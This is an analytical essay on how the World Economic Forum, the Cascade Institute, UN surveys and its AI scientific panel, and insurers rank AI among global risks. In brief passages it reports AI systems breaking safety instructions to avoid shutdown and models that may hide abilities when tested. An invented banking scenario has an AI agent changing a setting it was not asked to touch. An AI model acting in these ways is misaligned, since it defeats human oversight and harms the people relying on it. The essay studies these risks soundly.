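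Survey respondents shared some of this concern. In the 2024 map, the only two risks they linked to AI as causes were "technological power concentration" and cyber insecurity. The Forum later merged technological power concentration into a wider item on the concentration of strategic resources and technologies, and that item is not on AI's map in 2026. Respondents may have stopped worrying about powerful AI companies, or they may be less likely to think of AI when an item also covers minerals.

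The Forum's 2024 map was smaller. It showed AI and technological power concentration together and linked the pair to only seven other risks, compared with 13 for AI alone in 2026. Armed conflict was missing from the 2024 map too. Unemployment was also missing, even though the Forum's definition of it already mentioned automation. The 2026 map includes unemployment, but by then the Forum had combined it with lack of economic opportunity, which was already on the 2024 map. More people probably now expect AI to eliminate jobs, but the change in the list makes it hard to say how many more.

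War was prominent in both chapters. In 2024, the Forum worried that an AI system might not understand the unwritten rules of military posturing and might mistake a fighter jet flying close to a border for the start of an attack. That year, it discussed jobs mainly in a separate chapter on economic development, so the labour argument in the 2026 AI chapter is less new than its placement suggests.

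Between 2024 and 2026, the Forum's recommendations changed more than the dangers it described. Its proposed solutions in 2024 included licences for the most powerful AI systems, tiered access to computing power, compulsory incident reports and audits, all of which would apply directly to companies that build or run AI. In 2026, it wrote mostly about retraining, support for people who lose their jobs, public education and better monitoring of labour markets. It also called for international minimum standards on safety and transparency, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. But it proposed nothing specific for companies that use AI agents to develop AI, even though it had just described how those companies might lose control of the agents.

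## The Cascade Institute's model of interacting crises

The World Economic Forum's map shows which risks people connect, but not how one leads to another. Researchers at the Cascade Institute have tried to explain this. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes how slow processes and sudden events combine to push one system into crisis, and how the crisis then spreads to other systems. The paper has only one sentence on AI, but the institute has since added AI to its list of the main stresses on the world.

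### Stress, trigger and crisis

In this model, a system is a set of connected parts that together behave in ways no part does alone. The global food system, for example, includes farms, ships, traders and trade rules. Harvests and prices change constantly, but feedback usually keeps them within a familiar range, which Lawrence and colleagues call an equilibrium. If grain becomes scarce, its price rises, farmers plant more, and the price comes down again.

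In the Cascade Institute's model, a system is like a ball rolling around in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the sides, and it rolls back. A stress is a slow process that makes the valley shallower. A trigger is a fast event that pushes the ball, and once the valley is shallow enough, a push that once would have done little sends the ball over the edge. The system is in crisis if it has left its valley, has not settled in another one, and is causing significant harm to people. The crisis ends when the ball rolls back or settles in a new valley, which may be better or worse than the old one.

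*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024), a shorter guide to the model, distinguishes stresses, which act over years or decades, from triggers, which act over seconds to weeks. In a forest fire, drought is the stress that dries out the forest and lightning is the trigger that ignites it. In the model, a crisis requires both. Stresses tend to cover large areas and are somewhat predictable, while triggers are usually local and close to random. For example, a fruit vendor's self-immolation in Tunisia sparked the Arab Spring, and nobody could have predicted the person or the town.

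The guide divides stresses into pressures, contradictions and vulnerabilities. A pressure builds up until something releases it, as when old grievances erupt in a revolt. A contradiction is a process that undermines itself, as when unregulated markets damage the environment they depend on. A vulnerability is a way for a system to fail that emerges as the system becomes more complex. Much of the institute's later writing on AI concerns vulnerabilities.

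The 2008 financial crisis illustrates the model. The stresses were that institutions around the world had been trading opaque securities backed by overpriced housing, and owned so many of the same ones that their finances depended on each other. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger, and a cascade of defaults followed. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing commercial banks, slashing interest rates and pumping money into the economy. But the economy settled into a new equilibrium of low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic.

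The model does not count a lasting harm as a crisis. Lawrence and colleagues point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for long periods because they were stable. If people permanently lost control of their governments to AI, and the new arrangement was stable, the model would count only the upheaval of the transition as a crisis. The lasting loss of control, which would be the worst part of the outcome, would count as an equilibrium.

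### How one crisis reaches another

Lawrence and colleagues define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Two systems would technically be enough, but the researchers see little need for the term until there are at least three, when the interactions become much harder to follow.

The main links between systems in the Cascade Institute's model come from ecology, where Rocha and colleagues had compared 30 abrupt changes in ecosystems. Two systems can share a stress, such as an ageing population, which puts more demand on hospitals and shrinks the workforce. They can also share a trigger, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in both energy and food.

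In a domino effect, a crisis in one system adds to the stresses in another, triggers a crisis there, or changes the course of one already under way. The pandemic deepened inequality, and government spending in response helped set off inflation. A stress can also produce a trigger in another system before there is any crisis. As the climate warms, animals lose their habitats and come into closer contact with people, which makes it more likely that a new virus will infect someone.

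The authors worry most about feedback between systems, in which each crisis keeps making the other worse. In one of their examples, economic turmoil helps a nationalist leader take power. The leader cuts the country off from world trade, which deepens the turmoil, then becomes more popular by blaming foreigners for it. They say this has happened in the last decade in countries including Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka, though they don't test it against other explanations.

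They also claim that crises are becoming larger, more frequent and more likely to coincide. They call the increase in frequency "acceleration", which can occur without an accelerant in the sense used earlier. Conversely, AI could speed up a military crisis without making such crises more common.

### AI on the lists of stresses

The 2024 article lists AI as one of five radical changes taking place at the same time, alongside changes in the climate, energy, international security and the world economy. It describes AI as transforming the information system, with unclear effects on jobs, decisions and security.

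The Cascade Institute then made AI a separate entry in an undated "preliminary" list of 12 global systemic stresses. The twelfth entry is the spread of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute calls the effects "still nascent" and says they include lost jobs, AI that doesn't share human aims, accidents in automated critical systems, and more cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance.

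*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) expands the list to 14 stresses and widens the last entry to AI in general. It also counts how many of nine global systems each stress affects: climate, ecology, food, energy, the economy, infrastructure, health, national social order and governance, and world order. The last column of the table compares the report's profile of AI with the other 13 stresses.

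| Preliminary list | 2025 list | Systems affected | How AI adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate heating | Climate heating | 6 | Emissions from data centres |
| Biodiversity loss and ecological degradation | Ecological degradation | 4 | None given |
| Not listed | Toxicity | 4 | None given |
| Zoonotic viral diseases | Zoonotic disease transfer | 4 | None given |
| Demographic divergence | Demographic divergence | 3 | None given |
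| Vulnerability of food supply | Industrial food production | 5 | Competition for water |
| Energy transition | Changing energy supply | 6 | Electricity demand |
| Vulnerability of the financial system | Financial interconnectedness | 3 | Closer, more opaque connections |
| Dysfunctions in the global economy | Economic headwinds | 5 | Part of the shift to rival economic blocs |
| Not listed | Economic inequality | 4 | Lost jobs, gains for a few |
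| Ideological polarization and epistemic fragmentation | Ideological fragmentation and polarization | 6 | False information and extremist content |
| Populist authoritarian governance | Political-institutional decay | 4 | Mass surveillance, lower trust |
| Great power hegemonic transition | Geopolitical transition | 4 | Arms race, new weapons |
| Large language model AI | Propagation of AI | 6 | – |

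In the Cascade Institute's model, AI is formally a separate stress that originates in infrastructure and affects the economy, energy, food, national governance and world order. It also worsens other stresses. The institute explicitly says that AI aggravates polarization and the geopolitical transition, and the harms it describes match the processes behind seven other stresses.

The list doesn't include triggers, because the institute chose to track slow processes. But AI could also cause trigger events, such as a cyberattack or an accident in an automated power system. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that countries racing to develop AI could miscalculate and escalate, especially if one of them made a breakthrough.

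In the model, AI affects six systems, tying with climate heating, energy and polarization for the most. The report cautions that this count measures breadth, not severity, so the tie does not mean that AI is as dangerous as climate change. The ranking also depends on small decisions about what to count. The report says that data centres' carbon emissions could more than double by 2030, but it does not count climate among the six systems AI affects. If it did, AI would rank first alone.

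The report's evidence on AI is uneven. On jobs, Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 2,778 AI experts collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, which suggests that these forecasts aren't very stable. The report also cites an International Labour Organization estimate that one person in four currently has a job with some exposure to displacement. Neither figure shows how much work AI has displaced, because the first is a forecast of what AI might be able to do and the second is an estimate of how many people's jobs are exposed.

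The report goes further than the World Economic Forum's 2026 chapter in saying that AI creates "non-negligible existential risks", which could come from a sudden catastrophe or from harms that accumulate. It doesn't say how either would develop from the stresses it lists.

### Canadian banks and their AI suppliers

The institute has studied AI most closely in finance. *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) covers the risks to banks, insurers and pension funds that use AI, invest in it, or operate in a society that it changes.

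The first danger is that Canadian institutions depend on AI to approve loans, process insurance claims, trade and detect fraud, and most of these systems run on cloud services from a few American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the world cloud market, so a long outage at one of them could disrupt several large Canadian institutions at once. Collins adds that staff can no longer easily do much of this work by hand. Backup generators can keep a data centre running for hours, but not for the days or weeks a serious power failure might last. The Canadian government plans a national cloud, which would reduce exposure to American law and politics, but Collins warns that data centres could still be too concentrated.

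Institutions that own no AI companies directly are still exposed to them through the stock market. Seven large American technology firms make up over 30 per cent of the S&P 500's value, so a fund that tracks the index depends heavily on them. Collins doesn't take a side on whether AI shares are in a bubble, but he argues that a crash could happen even if AI proves as useful as its supporters hope. He notes that many early investors in railways and the internet were ruined, even though both technologies changed the world.

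Collins concludes that the wider effects on politics, society and relations between states are the least visible dangers, the ones financial institutions are least prepared for, and potentially the most consequential. These dangers can also reinforce each other. If data centres run short of power or water, for example, governments may restrict them, investors may lose confidence, and AI shares may fall, while the same shortage disrupts the systems that banks use every day. He therefore advises institutions to study how risks interact, test how their loans to data-centre builders would perform in a downturn, and spread their investments more widely.

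The study is more convincing about what could fail together than about how likely that is. The market shares show that many banks have the same suppliers, but not how often those suppliers will fail. The weakest statistic is probably one that Collins takes from another study, in which 80 per cent of companies said their AI agents had taken unintended actions. That could mean anything from a badly worded email to a leak of customer data.

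One case in the study is hard to fit into the institute's model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of security weaknesses across every major operating system. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an urgent meeting. The institute's model classes AI's spread as a slow stress, but here a single new AI model changed the danger almost overnight. The closest match in the 2024 article is the straw that breaks the camel's back, where the last addition to a stress is itself the trigger. The announcement was only a potential trigger, since it didn't push the banking system into crisis.

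### An illustration: a heatwave and a fraud check

This invented case follows one AI stress through the whole model. Over ten years, most banks in a country hand their fraud checks to AI systems that run on the same two cloud services. The checks become faster and cheaper, and the banks lay off most of the people who used to do them. The payment system still works normally, but it has fewer ways to recover if something breaks.

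The trigger is a heatwave. Air conditioners overload the power grid and cause a blackout. A day later, the generators at one of the cloud companies run out of fuel, and within the hour half the banks lose their fraud checks. Most of them stop payments rather than let them through unchecked. The payment system is now in crisis, with shops unable to pay suppliers and employers missing payday.

The crisis then spreads in several ways. The heatwave has also filled the hospitals, so two systems share a trigger. Some small firms go bankrupt because nobody can pay them, which is a domino effect. Then a forged video circulates of a bank's head admitting that the bank has no money. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank limits withdrawals. The limits create feedback by seeming to confirm the rumour.

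Ten years earlier, the same blackout would have been only a nuisance. The institute calls blaming only the heatwave "trigger fixation", and its main practical lesson is that leaders who make this mistake will leave the banks just as exposed to the next fault. The cascade could still be stopped at almost any point. Regulators might let banks pay wages without the usual checks, the central bank might lend freely, or banks that use the other cloud service might take over urgent payments.

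In this version AI is an amplifier, because the blackout would have done some harm anyway. In a second version, an AI agent at the cloud company takes the place of the heatwave. Told to reduce false alarms, the agent changes a shared setting that nobody had asked it to touch, which shuts down the checks. The shared dependence and everything that follows are the same, but the harm now starts with an AI system, so AI is an independent threat. Preventing that failure would require better control of the agent. Restoring some manual checks would help in both cases.

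### What the institute dislikes about risk lists

Lawrence and colleagues complain that many annual reports mix single events with long processes, and possible problems with current ones. A report might list an asset crash beside an ageing population as if the two were directly comparable. The reports also explain poorly how their risks cause one another.

Respondents have to give the World Economic Forum's broad item on AI a single score, which covers the gradual loss of office jobs, forgeries that people make today, and a loss of human control that may never happen. The Cascade Institute's own entry isn't much more precise. It groups lost jobs, cyberattacks, false information, resource use and arms races under a single stress, although some of those are events rather than stresses.

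Lawrence and colleagues add in their guide that survey respondents may be thinking of whatever is in the news. As possible evidence, they note that only four of the Forum's top ten risks for 2023 were still in the top ten in 2024. Some of that turnover may have come from changes to the list. AI's ten-year rank has also barely moved since 2024, although AI was in the news throughout.

Lawrence and colleagues also object that the lines on the Forum's maps show only that risks tend to occur together. This is partly out of date, because since at least 2024 the lines have shown what respondents believe about causes. They also note that scientists asked about the same risks generally considered them more likely and more harmful than the Forum's respondents had. This suggests that the choice of respondents matters, but it doesn't show which group was right.

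The institute draws on the reports it criticizes. It compiled its 14 stresses by reviewing assessments from the Forum, insurers, consultancies, governments and others, and selecting what fitted its definition. Its profile of AI cites the Forum's 2025 report and a list of top risks from the consultancy Eurasia Group. AI's place on the institute's list is therefore weak evidence that the other lists are right to include it.

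### Too vague, too old or too gloomy

Some critics consider "polycrisis" a fashionable name for everything wrong with the world. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the word would be of little use if it meant any set of simultaneous crises, so they require causal links between them. But they admit that their threshold for harm "remains somewhat ambiguous", and they offer their division of the world into systems as only one plausible scheme. It had eight systems in 2024 and nine in 2025. People could therefore agree on every fact about an AI disaster and still disagree about whether it was part of a polycrisis.

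The columnist Andreas Kluth objected in 2023 that crises have always overlapped, so nobody needs a new word. The authors agree that polycrises have happened before. They count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the 2008 financial crisis as examples, and mention regional ones as far back as the Bronze Age. But they think the world has never been so closely connected, or the environment so disrupted by people. Between 1980 and 2020, for instance, air freight increased sixfold and the share of the world's population using the internet rose from almost zero to 60 per cent.

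These figures make it plausible that crises spread faster, but they don't establish that crises spread more than they used to. A country with many trading partners is exposed to disruptions from more places, but it can also replace a failed supplier more easily. The paper's stronger point is that connections are most dangerous when the connected parts are alike, because one fault can then affect all of them. That could apply to AI if thousands of organizations came to rely on the same few models.

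Lawrence and colleagues also reject the international relations scholar Daniel Drezner's claim that polycrisis arguments are "neo-Malthusian", meaning that they blame too much on population growth and scarce resources. Their objection is mostly right. Scarcity plays a part in several of the institute's stresses, but AI, polarization and financial connections are dangerous largely for other reasons.

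I find it harder to dismiss the objection that crises also prompt solutions. The pandemic led to vaccines in record time, and high fossil-fuel prices can encourage investment in clean energy. The authors reply that one crisis can occasionally dampen another, and that a crisis may end in a better equilibrium. They advise people who want change to prepare for such moments. But they regard crises that worsen each other as the real danger, and their diagrams show only these feedback loops.

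This leaves the account of AI one-sided. The 2025 report mentions "yet-to-be-determined benefits" but doesn't say which of the nine systems AI might strengthen. Yet its section on diseases recommends Epiwatch and BlueDot, two services that use AI to monitor and predict outbreaks. If they warn health officials earlier, AI makes a pandemic less likely. A fair diagram would also need an arrow for this effect, and its size might matter as much as that of any harmful one.

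### Could events prove the model wrong?

Lawrence and colleagues write in their guide that no analysis of stresses has yet predicted precisely when and where a system would tip into crisis, and that none has rigorously assessed how several stresses interact. The institute argues that it can still track the stresses and warn that a system is becoming fragile. This is reasonable, since an engineer can likewise warn that a bridge is weak without knowing which lorry will bring it down.

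Lawrence and colleagues write that if stresses keep getting worse, one trigger or another will "almost inevitably" cause a crisis. They give no deadline, so a decade without a crisis wouldn't refute the claim. They also say that an event only becomes a trigger because stresses have already weakened the system. Unless someone measures those stresses beforehand, the model fits whether a cyberattack does little damage or a great deal, because one can decide afterwards how stressed the system must have been.

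The sources the institute suggests for tracking AI don't solve this. Three record incidents involving AI, another records cyberattacks, and a fifth rates the safety efforts of seven AI companies. Incidents are events, which the institute wants to separate from slow processes, and their number can rise just because more people use AI or more journalists report on it. Climate heating has a much better measure, the planet's average temperature.

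The model contains a claim about AI that researchers could test. In the model, a stressed system takes more time and money to recover from shocks. If AI is stressing the banks, those that depend heavily on shared AI suppliers should recover more slowly from outages of a given size than similar banks that don't, and the difference should grow as their dependence increases. Several years without this difference would count against the claim, at least for banks. To test it, researchers would need to know which institutions use which models and cloud services, how much of their work staff could still do by hand, and how long each outage lasted.

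## United Nations assessments: AI as a risk the world is unprepared for

The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), published in 2025, combines how important respondents think a risk is with how well they think international institutions could handle it, because two equally large dangers call for different responses if the world has a defence against only one. AI ranked only 17th of 28 risks for importance, but the UN counts it among eleven "Global Vulnerabilities" because respondents also thought institutions were poorly prepared for it. The UN has since published a second edition, in September 2026, and set up a panel of scientists to study AI directly.

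### How AI became one of eleven vulnerabilities

The United Nations ran its first survey online between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 responses from 136 countries. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the effects would be if it did. The United Nations' *Risk Explorer*, a companion website, multiplies the two ratings to get a risk's importance, which can range from 1 to 49. AI scored 31.0, equivalent to ratings of about 5.6 on both scales. Failure to act on climate change came first with 37.2, and events in space, such as solar storms, came last with 23.4.

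Rating likelihood separately avoids a problem with the World Economic Forum's severity scale, which leaves respondents to decide how to account for probability. But multiplying the two ratings does not give an estimate of expected harm, because the likelihood ratings need not be proportional to probability. A 2 might mean one chance in a hundred and a 6 might mean four chances in five, yet the 6 counts for only three times as much.

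To measure preparedness, the United Nations gave each respondent five randomly chosen risks from the list. Respondents rated how well multilateral institutions could identify each risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage. The preparedness score is the average of these three ratings.

| 2024 survey | AI and frontier technologies | Technology-driven power concentration | Average of all 28 risks |
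|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (1 to 49) | 31.0 (17th) | 30.8 (19th) | – |
| Ability to identify (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Ability to reduce (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Ability to mitigate (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall preparedness (1 to 7) | 4.1 (8th least prepared) | 4.1 (6th least prepared) | 4.3 |

AI's low preparedness score comes almost entirely from its low score for identification. Respondents thought institutions were about as able to reduce and mitigate AI's harms as those of the average risk, but much less able to identify them in advance. Only space events, cybersecurity failures and geoengineering disasters scored lower for identification. This suggests that better monitoring of AI would reassure respondents more than better emergency plans would.

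Respondents considered the world's institutions mediocre at handling nearly all of the 28 risks, and slightly worse than average at handling AI. Overall preparedness scores ranged only from 3.6 to 4.8. AI scored 4.1, which is just above the middle of the scale and 0.2 below the average.

The UN then plotted importance against preparedness and picked out risks that were high on the first and low on the second. False information stood out most. The other ten vulnerabilities fall into three clusters:

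- an environmental cluster of pollution, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and resource shortages
- a societal cluster of pandemics, other biological risks and mass movement of people
- a technological cluster of cybersecurity failures, AI and power concentration

Seven risks that ranked above AI for importance missed the list, including climate inaction, inequality, large-scale war and weapons of mass destruction. A rough way to show how this can happen is to subtract each preparedness score from 8, so that a higher number means less prepared, and multiply the result by importance. AI then scores about 121 (31.0 × 3.9) and rises from 17th to tenth, while climate inaction scores about 119 (37.2 × 3.2) and falls from first to 14th. Less than two points separate the tenth and 14th risks, so small changes in the ratings could reverse their order.

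The UN may have combined the scores differently, since it gives neither a formula nor a cutoff. The two scores alone also can't explain its list. The growth of non-State actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, ranked one place above power concentration for importance and had a lower preparedness score (3.9 against 4.1). Any consistent rule that included power concentration would have included non-State actors too, but the UN left them out. AI's place among the eleven may therefore also partly reflect judgement about which risks belong together.

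A severity ranking can make AI look at least as serious a risk as an assessment that counts preparedness. AI ranked sixth for severity over ten years in the Forum's 2024 edition, well above its 17th place for importance in the UN survey. The surveys used different lists of risks, time horizons and respondents, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Within the UN survey, counting preparedness moves AI above risks that respondents considered more important.

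About 42 per cent of the UN's respondents expected AI to start doing serious global harm within one to seven years, the largest share for any risk in that period. This fits the view that AI ranks low on the Forum's two-year list because people think most of its harms are still to come. By contrast, 84 per cent thought false information was already doing such harm.

### Preparedness by opinion

A preparedness score is useful to governments because they can often improve their defences even when they can't remove the danger. But the score is hard to interpret, as the climate change result shows. Respondents ranked climate inaction as the most important risk, yet rated institutions better prepared for it than for any other. They probably gave institutions credit for decades of treaties, conferences and scientific reports, even though they didn't expect these to solve the problem. Similarly,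 a few AI summits might raise AI's score without making anyone safer.

Combining the two measures also counts some factors twice. A risk that institutions are bad at preventing is more likely to happen, and a careful respondent would already have allowed for this when rating its likelihood. Likewise, the severity rating should already account for a poor ability to limit the damage.

The question covers only multilateral institutions, but companies and national governments control much of what can be done about AI. For example, a company could withdraw a faulty model within hours, before the UN had met. AI's low score is therefore evidence about how prepared international bodies are, and the world as a whole might be better or worse prepared.

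The survey asked each person about preparedness for only five of 28 risks, so few people produced each score, and at most about 198 rated preparedness for AI. The number may be lower, because these questions came last and the United Nations kept responses from people who had completed only 53 per cent of the survey.

The respondents weren't a random sample either. The UN sought out civil society groups with UN consultative status and companies in its Global Compact, along with risk experts, government representatives and its own staff. Civil society and risk experts made up 74 per cent of respondents and business under 10 per cent, whereas business was the largest group in the Forum's survey. UN employees slightly outnumbered government representatives and were partly rating their own employer. The respondents know international institutions unusually well, but they may also be unusually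 keen on international action, which they chose as the most effective response to global risks.

It would be better to measure directly what institutions can do. Researchers could check whether companies must report serious AI accidents to an international body, how quickly the reports would arrive, and whether anyone there has the power to act on them. They would learn even more by rehearsing such an accident. Opinions are easier to collect and allow comparisons between risks as different as AI and pandemics, but they can't replace these tests.

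### AI, powerful companies and regional fears

The United Nations defines its AI item as the negative effects, intended or not, of progress in AI and related technologies, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Three of these four match or closely resemble other items on the list. This overlap is even more explicit than in the Forum's survey, and the examples describe AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks. The definition could include a loss of human control over AI, but doesn't mention it.

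The separate item on technology-driven power concentration covers influence and resources that technology helps concentrate in a few hands, particularly those of private companies. It extends beyond AI, since a social media company could hold such power without building an AI model. Keeping it separate is useful because AI could work exactly as its makers intend and still give them too much power. Respondents rated the two items almost identically for importance and overall preparedness. They thought institutions were better at identifying concentrated power than AI's other harms, but slightly worse at addressing it.

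AI was among the ten most important risks in two of the survey's seven regions. One was Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and the other was Northern Africa and Western Asia, which includes the Gulf. A year later, the Forum's poll of business leaders also found high concern about AI in South-East Asia and the Gulf. The polls asked different people different questions, so their agreement is encouraging, but the UN's results for these regions come from only 90 and 71 respondents. Europe and North America had 514 respondents and therefore far more influence on the global ranking, and AI was outside their top ten.

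### AI's part in four imagined futures

The United Nations' *Scenarios* describes four possible futures between now and 2050, each built around a different shock. Across the four, cooperation between governments, companies and civil society ranges from collapse to very strong.

| Scenario | Cooperation | Main shock | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Collapsing | Ice shelves collapse and seas rise | Helps those who have it to protect themselves and gain power over others |
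| Status quo | Uncoordinated | A fake video campaign shows a country preparing to attack an ally | Not mentioned by name |
| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic | Improves as countries share more data, but remains unevenly spread |
| Breakthrough | Strong | A global cybersecurity failure | Spreads safely through joint work, with benefits for everyone |

AI does its most obvious damage in "Breakdown", where it widens the gap between rich and poor countries because it works well but helps only some of them to monitor a changing environment. The UN does not mention AI in "Status quo", but someone would probably use it to make the scenario's fake videos and translate them into local languages. Governments in that scenario respond by investing in data centres, which adds to pollution and electronic waste. AI could therefore amplify both war fever and environmental damage there.

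None of the four futures starts with an AI failure, although AI is one of the eleven vulnerabilities. One reason may be that the United Nations built the scenarios on the ten risks with the most connections to others, and AI isn't in the top ten in its table of the most strongly connected risks. For each risk in the survey, respondents could name only one other that would cause it, one that would make it worse and one that would result from it. This limit is even tighter than the Forum's five choices, so the survey may have missed many of AI's links.

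The scenarios also can't show how much cooperation would help, because the shock varies along with the level of cooperation. A cybersecurity failure that experts fix within hours is easier to survive than the loss of major ice shelves, however well governments cooperate. For a fair comparison, the UN would have to put the same shock into all four scenarios. For example, it could suppose that a widely used AI agent starts damaging hospital records everywhere, and work out how soon people in each scenario would notice, who could switch the agent off and which countries would hear about it last.

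### What changed by 2026

The first survey was already old when the UN published it, and its preface acknowledges that circumstances had changed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that the UN conducted the second survey between 19 February and 24 April 2026, about two years after the first. The UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and says concern about AI, including the power it concentrates, "rose sharply".

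The Marathi-language newspaper Sakal, in *तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?* (2026), lists AI 11th for importance in the new edition, up six places from 2024. The ten risks listed above AI were also above it in 2024, so AI must have passed the six others that were then ahead of it: resource shortages, mass movement of people, pandemics, other biological risks, cybersecurity failures and weapons of mass destruction. Pandemics and other biological risks fell the most in importance, so at least two of AI's six places may be due more to fading memories of COVID-19 than to AI.

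Institutions' preparedness for AI seems to have worsened relative to other risks. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), AI ranked 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, where 28th is the least prepared, down from 21st in the first survey in 2024. Power concentration rose slightly, from 23rd to 22nd. A small drop in AI's score could explain its fall, since only a tenth of a point separated it from the risk three places below it in 2024.

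allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* reports that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, while concern about AI and the power of technology companies grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. The UN's results no longer show AI as mainly an Asian and Middle Eastern concern, though that earlier pattern may not have been reliable because so few people in those regions took part in 2024.

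### A scientific panel in place of a poll

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms as individuals. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to review every year the existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what policies to adopt.

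The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, presents the panel's first findings. The report represents a "broad consensus", so members need not agree with every point, and it is not an official UN position.

A survey can rank AI alongside war and pollution, but gives little idea of why people answered as they did. The panel cites studies, explains how harms might occur and lists questions it can't yet answer, but doesn't rank AI against other dangers or estimate probabilities. Its claims are easier to check than survey ratings because readers can look up the studies it cites.

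The panel's findings also help explain why respondents thought institutions were so bad at identifying AI's dangers. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what governments see. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and might hide dangerous abilities. Many governments cannot check for themselves. The panel says even most rich countries' governments lack the technical staff to keep up, and it cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. These facts are better evidence of poor preparedness than the survey scores, though they don't show how much harm will result.

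The United Nations panel's main concern about systemic risk is AI agents that interact. It warns that they could fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and that testing one agent at a time can't detect such problems. For example, if many companies let agents buy their supplies, and each agent reacted to news of a shortage by ordering early, together they could empty the warehouses even though each was doing its job. Human buyers hoard too, so AI would amplify or accelerate the shortage here rather than pose an independent threat. The panel calls these risks "still poorly understood" and doesn't estimate how common they are.

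The panel also calls sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, a "systemic risk", and links it to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The harm could affect many people, but this is a looser use of the term because the panel doesn't show that one person's crisis spreads to others.

Its evidence on concentration is more precise. Like the Forum in 2024, the panel finds that single companies dominate several steps in making advanced AI. It also reports that 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. The panel expects this concentration to cause high prices, dependence on foreign suppliers and weaker democratic accountability. These findings support the survey respondents' worry about concentrated power, although market share alone doesn't prove that a company will abuse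 its power.

The panel describes AI in all three roles, though in different words. It says AI can "amplify existing threats" such as fraud and disinformation. AI is an accelerant in cybersecurity, where it finds weaknesses faster than human teams can. Mozilla used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser, but fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. Attackers could use the same ability. Loss of control over AI agents would be an independent threat, and the panel says reliable methods to prevent it are lacking. Its evidence includes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen outside the laboratory.

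AI also appears as a remedy for other crises. Monitoring platforms that use AI track food security in more than 90 countries by combining data on climate, conflict and the economy. Early warnings can trigger cash payments or food aid before families skip meals or sell their belongings. The panel cites evidence from 12 countries that such early help improves diets, and says automation can cut reporting times from weeks or months to hours. The improvement in diets mainly shows that early aid works. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare warnings made with and without AI.

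### What the panel can't yet settle

The United Nations panel acknowledges that nobody understands well how individual interactions with AI add up to effects on trust, politics and social cohesion. Several of the causal links in accounts of polycrisis depend on this process. The panel is also unsure how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. It cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect.

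The report is less cautious elsewhere. It states that AI deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but later says that experts disagree about AI's role in particular cases. The panel first met in March 2026 and finished the report in about three months, which may explain some of this unevenness.

The panel is also not a fully independent source of expert opinion. It repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, and Bengio also led that assessment, which involved over 100 experts.

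The panel plans further briefs on particular subjects, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. This later work won't fill the largest gap, because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters. It can't assess autonomous weapons or an AI warning system that mistakes a missile test for an attack. In the UN's 2026 survey, large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon risks would strike, more than any other risk.

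## Insurers and reinsurers: fear of AI, few claims and the problem of shared failure

Insurers publish risk lists much like those of the World Economic Forum and the United Nations, but they also know how much they have paid out. For AI, the lists and the payouts don't match. In January 2026 the German insurer Allianz used a poll to rank the world's business risks, and AI came second. In November it said, based on claims, that AI would not make the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses. The poll may overstate the danger. But claims are also a poor guide to a fault that could hit thousands of customers on the same day, because such a fault produces almost no claims before it happens.

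### Three polls and a watch list

For Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), 3,338 people in 97 countries named up to three risks they considered most important for an industry they knew well. The respondents were customers, brokers, trade organizations and Allianz Commercial's own underwriters, claims experts and other staff. Insurance Business' *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer* reports that 42 per cent chose cyber incidents, 32 per cent AI and 29 per cent business interruption. The poll concerns harm to companies over the coming year, so someone could choose AI because a copyright lawsuit is likely, without thinking AI a threat to the world. When Allianz asked 1,084 respondents about AI's effect on their industry, 44 per cent saw more benefits than risks and 19 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

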